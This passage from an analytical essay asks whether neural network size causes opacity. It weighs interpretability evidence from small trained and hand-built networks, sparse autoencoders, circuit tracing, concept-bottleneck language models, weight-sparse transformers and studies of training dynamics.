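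Readers of the post have also tried to explain the network. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, a commenter gives a formula that fits four of the units well, but says they only partly understand how the weights produce this behaviour. Another reader in the same discussion found that removing almost any unit badly hurts the network's accuracy, so no small circuit computes the answer alone. The network also seems to work differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. None of these analyses meets ARC's standard for a full explanation.

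That standard requires an estimate of the network's accuracy, worked out from its weights, that is at least as good as one obtained by testing the network on random lists with the same amount of computing. ARC considers this easier than a full understanding, but would still call it a major research breakthrough for most of its larger networks. Søgaard's definition only concerns why the network gives its outputs in general, and someone might be able to explain that without being able to calculate how often the network is wrong. But most of the hidden units are unexplained, so experts can't yet explain the outputs in general either.

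### Networks that people build

ARC used what it had learned to build a network for the same task by hand. The handmade network has 22 hidden units and 726 parameters, and it gets 99% of lists right, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. It is larger than the trained network but easier to explain, because its designers know what every unit is for.

A compiler can automate this kind of construction. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues presented in 2023, translates short programs into transformer weights. Given a program that counts how often each token occurs in a text, it produces a network whose parts correspond to the lines of the program. Researchers use such networks to test interpretability methods, since they already know how the networks work.

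Another comparison comes from AdderBoard, Papailiopoulos's leaderboard for the smallest transformers that can add two ten-digit numbers. It ranks hand-coded and trained networks separately. AI coding agents produced the first entries, which were trained networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By April 2026, the smallest trained network on the list had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10. Both got every test problem right.

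These counts are a little misleading. AdderBoard counts a reused number only once and ignores fixed formulas for the positions of the digits. As a result, much of a network's ability to add comes from its design rather than from the parameters counted. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a similar contest, where parameters that training doesn't change also count.

In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) describes a trained adder with only 57 parameters, which he developed with the AI model Claude. Much of it is easy to interpret. Three parameters place the ten digits along an arc of a circle, about 7.7 degrees apart. Attention uses only the digits' positions. Two hidden units handle carrying, and a version with only one failed.

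But his account of the carrying isn't consistent. In the introduction, he says the network can't use its earlier outputs and has to work out carries from the input digits. In a later section, he says the 57-parameter version uses "autoregressive carry propagation", which means that it does use its earlier outputs. Both methods are possible. In 27 + 15, the network writes the last digit, 2, first. It could then find the carry by adding 7 and 5, or by comparing 2 with 7 and finding that it is smaller. The write-up is self-published and mainly about how to make the network small, so this may be an error in the text. More experiments would probably settle the question, but the inconsistency shows that having only 57 parameters doesn't make the mechanism obvious.

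The hand-built networks are poor evidence about what experts can learn by inspection. Their designers understand them because they knew the algorithm in advance. Someone given the ten numbers of the smallest adder without notes might take a long time to work out what they do. Even so, hand-built networks are usually easier to decipher than trained ones, since people tend to give each unit one function and gradient descent does not favor that arrangement.

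### Short programs with long lives

Small computer programs can behave in ways that nobody knows how to predict. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules, and a machine with two symbols and five states needs only ten rules. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that any machine of this size that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops will stop within 47,176,870 steps.

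The record-holding machine isn't completely mysterious. Its millions of steps amount to repeatedly changing a number, which starts at 0:

- if the number is 3k, it becomes 5k + 6
- if it is 3k + 1, it becomes 5k + 9
- if it is 3k + 2, the machine stops

The numbers are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to the fifteenth number, 12,284, which is the first of the form 3k + 2. The three rules explain almost everything about the machine, but there is no known reason why it stops at the fifteenth number rather than the fifth or the fiftieth, except that the calculation turns out that way.

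Mathematicians cannot tell whether some machines with six states ever stop. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down. It stops if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. This almost certainly never happens, but nobody could prove it when the machine was discovered in 2024.

These machines are probably not inference-opaque. An expert can say what Antihydra does and why each step follows from the last, even if they can't predict the outcome, as with a double pendulum. But the machines show that a short list of parameters can have consequences no expert can foresee.

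Most networks can't behave like this, because a network with a fixed number of layers takes the same number of steps for every input and then stops. If it has finitely many possible inputs, a computer could in principle check them all. A recurrent network can run for as long as its input lasts, or indefinitely if it takes its own output as input. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with 886 units can imitate any Turing machine, provided its values can have unlimited precision, so no general method can predict whether such a network will ever finish.

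Loops also let a network do more with fewer parameters. Liu guesses in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that a recurrent network could add with fewer than ten parameters, since it needs little more than one unit for the current digit and one for the carry. A transformer that generates text is partly recurrent, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

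### Can the hypothesis be saved?

A defender of Søgaard's hypothesis could say that small networks give way once experts put in enough effort. The results so far support this only in part:

| Network | Parameters | Origin | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest of two numbers | 10 | trained | complete |
| Second-largest of three numbers | 32 | trained | more or less complete |
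| Ten-digit adder | 57 | trained | partial, with conflicting accounts of the carrying |
| Second-largest of ten numbers | 432 | trained | partial, most hidden units unexplained |
| Second-largest of ten numbers | 726 | built by hand | known from its design |
| Largest of four numbers | about 8,000 | trained | main mechanism known, irregularities unexplained |
| Modular addition | about 227,000 | trained | nearly complete |

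Experts have explained the modular addition network much better than a network with fewer than 1/500 as many parameters. The task probably helped, because modular addition has a neat mathematical solution that researchers could recognise when they saw waves in the weights. Successes like this are also more likely to be published than failures, so the published record may make small networks look more transparent than they are.

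Nobody has proved the 432-parameter network inexplicable, as the defender could point out, and someone may explain it soon. But the same is true of every large language model, and Søgaard calls those opaque because experts can't explain them now. By that standard, a small network that experts can't explain now should also count as opaque.

Another reply is that networks with thousands of parameters, or even hundreds, aren't small. This works for the modular addition network, but that network isn't a counterexample anyway. To exclude the 432-parameter network, the limit would have to be so low that a model could count as too big even if a person could compute its output in a day and its weights fit on one page. The hypothesis would then cover little more than networks with a few dozen parameters. It may well be true of those, but it would be a much weaker claim.

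The hypothesis is therefore probably false if "small" includes networks with several hundred parameters and if it requires that experts can explain them with today's methods. ARC's network is the strongest evidence against it, though it is only one network and few people have studied it in detail. Training likely made the network hard to explain by spreading the work over units that interact closely and have no separate roles. Its size can't be the reason, since ARC's larger hand-built network does the same job and is easy to explain.

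## Are larger networks harder to interpret in practice, and does shrinking them help?

We can't learn much about the effect of size by comparing ARC's 432-parameter network with the modular addition network, because they do different tasks and different teams studied them with different methods. We can learn more by applying one method to networks of many sizes, or by shrinking a network and seeing whether it becomes easier to explain.

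### Nine vision models and one test

Larger networks could be easier to interpret because a network with plenty of units can give each feature of an image its own unit, while a smaller one may have to represent several features with the same unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine image classifiers that ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.

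They picked 84 units at random from each network and tested whether crowd workers could tell what the units respond to. A worker saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then had to say which of two new images activates it more. Someone who guessed would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

With real photographs as examples, the workers were right about 80% of the time for every network. The newest designs did no better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and may have done slightly worse. Training on 400 million images instead of one million made no practical difference. The 80% figure also overstates how interpretable the networks are, because the two new images were the most extreme ones available, and accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images.

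One large difference appeared between two versions of the network ResNet-50, which are the same size. Developers had trained one of them to resist tiny malicious changes to its input images. When the examples were synthetic images instead of photographs, workers did significantly better on this version than on the ordinary one. The two have the same layout, so the difference must come from training.

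The study is good evidence that individual units in larger vision models are no harder to understand than those in smaller ones, at least over a thirteenfold range of sizes. It doesn't test whether people can explain the models' outputs, which also depend on how the units interact. And even if every unit is equally easy to understand, examining all of them takes ten times as long in a network with ten times as many units.

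### Explanations written by a language model

Software can examine far more units than people can. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to explain units. GPT-4 reads some texts along with a unit's activations and writes a short explanation, such as that the unit responds to films, characters and entertainment. It then predicts the unit's activations on other texts from the explanation alone. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the explanation scores.

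OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 units in the feed-forward stages of the largest version of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the method explained larger models less well. This supports the view that size makes networks harder to interpret.

But size may not be the direct cause. The Decoder mentions that units in later layers may be harder to explain, and larger language models usually have more layers. OpenAI also found that the scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, though even GPT-4 did worse than humans. Scores also rose when the researchers trained the models being explained with different activation functions (the nonlinear functions that the units apply, such as ReLU), which doesn't require changing the number of parameters.

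A low score can also mean that a short sentence is the wrong kind of explanation for a unit. If a unit responds to both film reviews and tax law, GPT-4 may mention only the film reviews, or write something so vague that it predicts little.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

If networks store more features than they have units, as the superposition hypothesis holds, we would expect units to have several unrelated meanings. Two units can store three features if each feature has its own direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the stored values point in its direction, then applying ReLU. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0.5, 0.5 and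 0, so the right features appear at half strength. Sharing units therefore works well when few features are active at the same time, but anyone who looks at a single unit sees a mixture of features.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger one whose features are untangled. If this is right, an ordinary network is hard to read partly because it has too few units for its features. Shrinking it would then make it harder to read, unless it also had fewer features to store.

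A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating the features. It is a separate network with one very wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce the values from a layer of the original network. During training, only a few of its hidden units can be active at once, so ideally each comes to represent a single feature. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The autoencoder never reproduces the values perfectly, and the features don't explain the part it misses.

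Researchers have looked for many more features as models have grown. In 2023, Anthropic searched for 4,096 features in a model with one block and 512 hidden units. A year later, it searched for up to 34 million in its Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI searched for 16 million in GPT-4. One person who spent a minute on each feature and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 283 years to look at 34 million. But the researchers chose these numbers, so they don't measure how many features the models have.

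The autoencoders can also be larger than the network they explain. Each block of GPT-2 small outputs 768 values for each token. An autoencoder with 32 features per value would have 24,576 features and about 38 million weights. Twelve of them, one for each block, would have about 453 million weights, more than three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small has. The autoencoders still help because people can consider the features one at a time, and only a few features are active for any given token. This suggests that size alone does not make a network opaque.

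### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from one to another. Researchers at Anthropic developed a method called circuit tracing to find this out. They replace a model's feed-forward stages with a substitute made of sparse features, run the resulting model on one prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

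In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial language models at the time. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these, along with features for capitals, led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step.

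Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Gao and colleagues identify two gaps in the method. It doesn't fully explain why the model attends to some earlier tokens over others, and the connections between features are noisy when calculated for the whole model, so researchers have to work on one prompt at a time to get clean results. The second gap matters because inference-opacity is about outputs in general, and an explanation of the Dallas prompt may not apply even to the same question in different words.

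We can't tell from one model's success rate of a quarter whether the model's size caused the failures. We would need the rate for smaller models on the same prompts, and Anthropic hasn't published the parameter count of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that a very large parameter count prevents experts from learning anything about why a model gives an output.

### A model with named concepts

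Researchers use autoencoders and circuit tracing to try to explain a model after training. The company Guide Labs instead trains language models to pass their results through a layer of named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) claim in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that such models become easier to understand as they grow.

Guide Labs inserts a concept module between the last block of a language model and the output head. It rebuilds the list of values that the last block produces for each position as a sum of three parts:

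- known concepts, which have names and descriptions
- unknown concepts, which the model learns by itself and nobody has named
- a residual, which is whatever the concepts leave out

The output head only computes weighted sums, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from individual concepts and the residual. If the known concepts contribute 3 to the score for "Paris", the unknown concepts 4 and the residual −1, the score is 6. Anyone can look up which concepts the 3 came from.

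Guide Labs got the known concepts by using software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merge them into just over 33,000 concepts. It then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. In a blind test, people thought the software's names fitted the evidence slightly better than names written by other people.

Madsen and colleagues trained models over three orders of magnitude of compute, meaning that the largest training runs took roughly a thousand times as many operations as the smallest. They did this both for models that write one token at a time and for diffusion models, which fill in blocks of masked tokens. They then used the results for the small diffusion models to predict how an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, would do on four metrics:

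| Metric | What it measures | Trend with more compute | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | errors in detecting the labelled concepts in a text | falls (better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss | overlap between known and unknown concepts | falls (better) | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | share of the output that comes from concepts, not the residual | rises (better) | 0.915 | 0.876 |
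| Known concept alignment | how well the tokens a concept promotes match its name, from 1 to 5 | rises (better) | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four metrics improved with compute for both kinds of model. More compute can mean more parameters or more training text, so the team also fitted the effect of each separately. The concept loss and the independence loss improved mainly with the number of parameters, and the alignment improved mainly with the amount of text.

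The models also remained reasonably capable. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the trends. Guide Labs measured its own design with its own metrics, and it used the same concept library for every model size. As a result, the concept module made up about 89% of the parameters of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The smallest models had little capacity for anything else, which may have worsened their results and exaggerated the improvement with size.

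Steerling-8B's independence loss of 1.55 is better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by the fit that treats parameters and text separately. That second fit matched the small models more closely. The loss also rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, so more training didn't always help.

Some of the metrics are less impressive than they look. In the "Paris" example, the concept contribution is (3 + 4) / (3 + 4 + 1) = 0.875, almost the same as Steerling-8B's, although the named concepts account for only 3 of the 8. A model could therefore score well by relying mostly on concepts that nobody has named. The concept loss is low partly because most concepts are absent from most texts. If a passage contained 10 of the 33,000 concepts, software that gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,000 would have a loss of about 0.003.

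Guide Labs also tried to steer the model by strengthening a concept, which better tests whether the concepts affect the output. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Further training with steering exercises improved the results. When researchers scored both the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, steering after this extra training did about as well as prompting for the concept had done before it.

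Even perfect results on these metrics would not make Steerling-8B inference-transparent in Søgaard's sense. The concept module comes after the transformer blocks, which contain most of the parameters, and nobody has broken those blocks down into concepts. An expert can say that "Paris" scored highest because a concept for capital cities was active, but not how the blocks activated that concept. The study does show that one useful kind of partial explanation can remain available, and perhaps improve, as a model grows.

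### Pruning and distillation

If a network is opaque because of its size, shrinking it should make it easier to explain. Developers already shrink networks to save memory and computing time, usually by pruning or distillation.

Pruning removes weights that matter little to the output. One well-known procedure, based on the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, trains a network, removes the smallest weights, resets the others to their starting values, and trains again. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, less than a twentieth are left after 14 rounds. Søgaard notes that networks can lose 19 of every 20 parameters this way with only a small drop in performance. But a million-parameter network would still have 50,000 parameters, which he considers too many for transparency, and GPT-2 small would have about 6 million.

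Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, the teacher. For a handwritten digit, the teacher might assign probabilities of 80% to 7, 15% to 1 and 5% to 9. The student learns to reproduce all three numbers. They contain more information than the label "7" because they also reflect similarities the teacher has learned between digits. Søgaard takes the success of such methods as proof that much smaller models can often summarise the behaviour of very large ones.

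A summary of a network's behaviour may not explain how the network produces it. In distillation, the student only has to match the teacher's outputs, and two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. The two exclusive-or networks, for example, do so with opposite roles for h2. A hospital that distilled its cancer detector into a small tree could learn which inputs the detector responds to, at least as far as the two agree, but it could not assume that the detector follows the same steps.

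The student may also differ from the teacher in the cases that matter. If the tree and the detector agree on 99% of scans, the tree does not explain the other 1%, which may include the detector's strangest mistakes.

### The trade-off between brevity and faithfulness

Søgaard compares these methods to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out a great deal, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. In the same way, a smaller substitute for a network is easier to understand but usually less faithful to the original. He calls this the abstractiveness–faithfulness trade-off, and proposes to choose the substitute that minimises a weighted sum:

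disagreement with the original + λ × size of the substitute

The number λ sets how much accuracy we will give up to make the substitute smaller. Suppose a tree with 10 tests disagrees with a network on 20% of inputs, and a tree with 200 tests disagrees on 5%. We add λ times the number of tests to each tree's disagreement and choose the tree with the lower total. If λ is 0.1 percentage points per test, the totals are 20 + 1 = 21 for the small tree and 5 + 20 = 25 for the large one, so we choose the small tree. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 20.5 and 15, so we choose the large one.

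This makes the choice explicit, and researchers can use learning theory to study how good a substitute of a given size can be. But the formula doesn't determine what λ should be. A customer who wants a rough idea of why a bank refused a loan needs a different value from an engineer looking for rare faults.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula uses size to measure how hard the substitute is to understand, which assumes what Søgaard's argument is supposed to establish. ARC's two networks for finding the second-largest of ten numbers show how this assumption can fail. The handmade network has more parameters than the trained one (726 against 432) and is more accurate, but experts understand it much better. If we wanted a substitute for some larger network that does this task, a high enough λ would select the trained network, which nobody can fully explain.

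We could fix the formula by replacing size with a better measure of difficulty, such as how long experts take to predict and explain the substitute's outputs. Measuring this would take a lot of work, but it would let researchers test whether smaller substitutes are easier to understand instead of assuming they are.

### Networks with most of their weights set to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept their networks large but removed nearly all the connections. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A unit in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so the model cannot easily spread one concept over many units.

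To measure how easy the models were to interpret, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two continuations. One task was to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could do it well, freezing every removed part at its average value. They counted the circuit's edges, which are its nonzero weights. The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

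The circuit for quotation marks has only nine edges. One unit is active for an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with a single bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers predicted this error before seeing it, which is much better evidence that they understood the circuit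 than its small size is.

The successes are still limited. Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges, including some that the circuit doesn't use. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the team thinks it would be difficult to trace without already knowing the task.

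Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. To try to get around this, the team trained sparse models to match the computations of an existing dense model, along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed a sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The bridges make a sparse model a more faithful substitute than an ordinary student model, which only has to match its teacher's outputs.

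### What happens when a sparse network grows?

The OpenAI team also made the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The larger models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. If opacity depended on total parameter count, the circuits should have become harder to isolate.

But adding zeros to a model also changes how densely its units connect. Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 units and 10,000 nonzero weights, and three ways of doubling its width:

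| Layer | Possible weights | Nonzero weights | Nonzero weights per unit | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 million | 10,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Same number of nonzero weights | 4 million | 10,000 | 5 | 0.25% |
| Same number per unit | 4 million | 20,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Same density | 4 million | 40,000 | 20 | 1% |

Gao and colleagues did the equivalent of the second row. Each unit had fewer connections, which is probably why the circuits became smaller. The result is evidence against using total parameter count as a measure of opacity, but it doesn't show what would happen if a network grew and its units stayed as densely connected.

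It also counts against description length. A description of the layer has to include the positions of the nonzero weights. If the positions follow no pattern, this takes about 81,000 bits for the original layer and 101,000 for the wider one. The wider models therefore have longer descriptions but smaller circuits.

If we count only nonzero weights as parameters, the wider models didn't grow at all, and a sparse model is far smaller than a dense one with the same layout. The comparison between sparse and dense models is then evidence that size matters. But the sparse model also has a much lower density, so we still can't say whether size or density made the difference.

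The same problem affects a study of single weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for when the weight matters, such as when the current word is a verb of speaking. To test the rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

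Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. If switching it back on only where the rule applies cuts that rise to 0.002, this recovers 80% of the effect. If switching it on only where the rule doesn't apply cuts the rise to 0.009, this recovers 10%. The rule would pass, because the researchers required at least 75% recovery where the rule applies and at most 25% elsewhere. They also rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would recover the whole effect without explaining it.

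The strictest version of the test used ten further samples of text that had played no part in writing the rule. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same layout, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

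The two story models are the most useful comparison because they have the same layout. About 98% of the weights in the sparse model are zero, so the dense model has roughly 50 times as many nonzero weights and about 50 times as many connections per unit. Both models have the same total number of weight positions, so that total can't explain the sixfold difference in the table. The difference could be due to either the number of nonzero weights or their density.

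Even in the sparse models, most of the nonzero weights failed the test. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases or how it works with other weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call this a starting point, not a full understanding.

### Size or density?

The results point in different directions, largely because the studies changed different things:

| Comparison | What changed | Did interpretation become harder with size? | Bearing on size as a cause |
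|---|---|---|---|
| Units in nine vision models | parameter count, design and training data | no clear effect | mildly against |
| GPT-4's explanations of units | size of the explained model | yes | for |
| Guide Labs' concept models | parameter count and training text | no, the developer's metrics improved | against, for partial explanations |
| Wider sparse models with the same number of nonzero weights | total parameter count and density | no, circuits became smaller | against total parameter count |
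| Sparse and dense models | number of nonzero weights and density | yes, if only nonzero weights count | can't separate size from density |

Researchers could separate size from density more cleanly by widening a sparse network while keeping the number of connections per unit the same. The network would then have more units, each as simple as before. If the circuits for the same tasks stayed small, parameter count alone would matter little for explaining those tasks.

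Some evidence hints that larger networks might be harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues say that scaling models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable remains a challenge. They also consider it possible that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. But a model with more nonzero weights can also learn more complicated behaviour, so an experiment would have to compare models on the same tasks and at the same level of ability. Otherwise, we couldn't tell whether the larger model was harder to explain because of its size or because of what it had learned.

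## Does size make training opaque?

People who understand what a trained network does may still not know how training produced its parameters. Søgaard argues that the number of parameters is not what makes this hard to know.

A spam filter with a vocabulary of a million words has about two million probabilities. Anyone with its training emails can still recalculate any one of them by counting, without looking at the others, just as with the filter trained on 20 emails. Søgaard concedes that a very large filter may be hard to predict as a whole, and he considers it inference-opaque but still training-transparent. He says the same of large decision trees, because the learning algorithm also sets their parameters by counting.

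At the other extreme, he considers a network with only two parameters. Training may have changed each of them thousands or millions of times, using batches whose order nobody recorded, and the final values can depend on that order. If he is right about both cases, a large parameter count is neither sufficient nor necessary for training-opacity, which he attributes to incrementality instead.

### A perceptron with two weights

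Suppose a perceptron classifies patients as ill or healthy using two test results, each recorded as the distance above or below normal. A weighted total of the results above 0 means "ill" and one below 0 means "healthy". Both weights start at 0, and the program trains on one patient at a time. If the prediction is right, the weights stay the same. If it is wrong, or the total is exactly 0, the program adds each result to its weight if the patient is ill and subtracts it if the patient is healthy.

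There are three patients in the training data:

- A has results 1 and 3 and is ill.
- B has results 3 and 1 and is ill.
- C has results −1 and −1 and is healthy.

If A comes first, the total is 0, so the weights become 1 and 3. Patient B then gets 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6 and patient C gets −4, which are both right, so training is over. The other orders work the same way, and the first patient always determines the weights. The last two columns show what happens to a new patient with results 2 and −1:

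| First patient | Final weights | Total for the new patient | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | −1 | healthy |
| B | 3 and 1 | 5 | ill |
| C | 1 and 1 | 1 | ill |

All three versions classify the training patients correctly. The weights 3 and 1 differ only because B came before A and C, but a doctor who saw them might conclude that the first test is more informative than the second.

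With three patients, losing the record of the order matters little, because anyone who has the data can try all six orders and find out which patient came first. With ten patients there are 3.6 million orders, and with 1,000 the number of orders has more than 2,500 digits. So a network with two parameters is training-opaque only if it learned from enough examples. Søgaard's example therefore needs a long training run, though not a large model.

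### Updates that don't depend on order

Training in small steps doesn't always make the order matter. A program can compute an average one number at a time by keeping a running total and a count, and it gets the same result in any order. Søgaard cites ID5R, a method for learning decision trees that Paul Utgoff published in 1989. It takes one training example at a time, but it keeps counts for every test it might use and rearranges the tree when a different test becomes the best. The same examples always produce the same tree, whatever their order. Its relatives ID4 and ID5 don't guarantee this, and Søgaard counts them as leading to training-opacity, so the opacity comes from dependence on order rather than from small updates.

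He also uses training history to separate the two kinds of opacity. Suppose one perceptron reaches the weights 1 and 3 by training, and another gets the same weights from a random-number generator. They make the same predictions for the same reasons, so they must be equally inference-opaque despite their different histories. The same coincidence is possible for a large network, though extremely unlikely. The argument is sound, and it shows that whatever makes a network's predictions hard to explain must be present in the finished network.

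His claim that size doesn't cause training-opacity is less secure, because he applies different standards to training and inference. He counts training as transparent if an expert can account for any parameter we pick, but counts inference as transparent only if the expert can hold in mind everything that matters to the output. The large spam filter would be transparent in both respects if experts could consider outputs one at a time, as he lets them consider parameters, and opaque in both if they had to grasp how two million probabilities arose together.

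Large decision trees are also a problem for his argument. The learning algorithm chooses a test at level 20 by counting only the examples that reach it, and the 19 tests above determine which examples do. Changing a few training examples can change the test at the top, and then possibly every test below it. An expert could recompute each test and still have little idea how the data shaped the tree as a whole.

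### What if the whole training run is public?

Some developers publish almost everything about a training run. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its Pythia language models with the training data, the order in which the models saw it, and 154 checkpoints for each model, each a copy of all the parameters at one moment during training. The MultiBERT language models come with a checkpoint for every 20,000 steps. Søgaard says that the training history gives access to what led a network to its function, which is otherwise inaccessible, so for him such a release should remove the main obstacle.

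The run may still be hard to repeat exactly. Computers round their results, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips add thousands of numbers at once and don't always add them in the same order.

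Such tiny differences can matter a great deal. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a small image classifier, changed one slightly, and trained both without randomness, using the same batches in the same order. To compare the trained copies, they measured how much the loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of final parameters. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies diverge. Reordering one network's units to match the other's didn't remove the difference, so the two had probably learned different functions.

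However, the same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of the training, and halfway through, only very large changes had any. Frequent checkpoints therefore help, because engineers can start a replay from late in the run, when rounding errors are less likely to lead to a different network.

Engineers who can repeat the run exactly can look up any weight after any batch, or leave out a batch and see what changes. But like the clerk who works out a forward pass by hand, they can do this without what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding. Researchers have this understanding if they can anticipate the general character of a result without doing the exact calculation, and can use this to get the behaviour they want. With training, they often can't. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, researchers drew the starting weights of the same network from two bell curves that differed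 only in width, and only one version learned the task. Researchers could confirm this from a perfect record of both runs, but the record wouldn't enable them to predict the result for a third width.

Size returns with the length of the record. For a network with n parameters and m batches, Søgaard says that a summary of the training history has to cover at least m × n² interactions. He describes this as the number of updates to the parameters, but that number is only m × n. The square makes sense if we count how each parameter affects the update of every other. Here are both figures for 10,000 batches:

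| Network | Parameters | Updates (m × n) | Interactions (m × n²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Digit network | 79,510 | 795 million | 63 trillion |

Training the network doesn't require calculating all these interactions, because the backward pass computes all the gradients together. But explaining why one weight changed as it did may require considering any of the other weights.

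Søgaard suggests predicting the final parameters from a few dozen properties of the dataset instead of following every step. With 20 properties, the digit network would need about 1.6 million numbers instead of 63 trillion. He admits that this skips the step-by-step history and that the result may still be too large for anyone to understand. He holds that size isn't a sufficient source of training-opacity, but his estimate implies that size makes the opacity much harder to remove.

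### Unpredictability with one variable

Stein and Raidl ask a wider question than Søgaard. They define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of notable aspects of how the weights develop, including how fast training converges and why some networks suddenly start to generalise long after memorising their data. They attribute this opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature, none of which is parameter count.

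The first is sensitivity to the starting point. Their illustration is the logistic map, a simple model of how an animal population changes from one generation to the next. If x is the population as a share of its maximum, the next value is r × x × (1 − x), where r is the growth rate. With r = 4, two populations that start close together soon have nothing to do with each other:

| Generation | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 |
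|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9984 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.357 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.842 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.996 |

A system with one variable and a one-line rule can therefore be unpredictable if we don't know its exact starting point. But we can explain why this happens, so the system isn't opaque in every sense. If we write x as the square of the sine of an angle, each step doubles the angle. Any error in the starting angle doubles too, so after ten steps it is 1,024 times as large. For most systems that behave like this, including neural networks, nobody has found such a simple explanation.

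The logistic map also illustrates chaos better than it illustrates training. Stein and Raidl's main evidence about networks shows that the method of choosing the starting weights matters, not that their exact values do. Kwok and colleagues' experiment shows that exact values can matter too. However, the distance between their two copies did not grow exponentially, although it would in the simplest mathematical models of instability.

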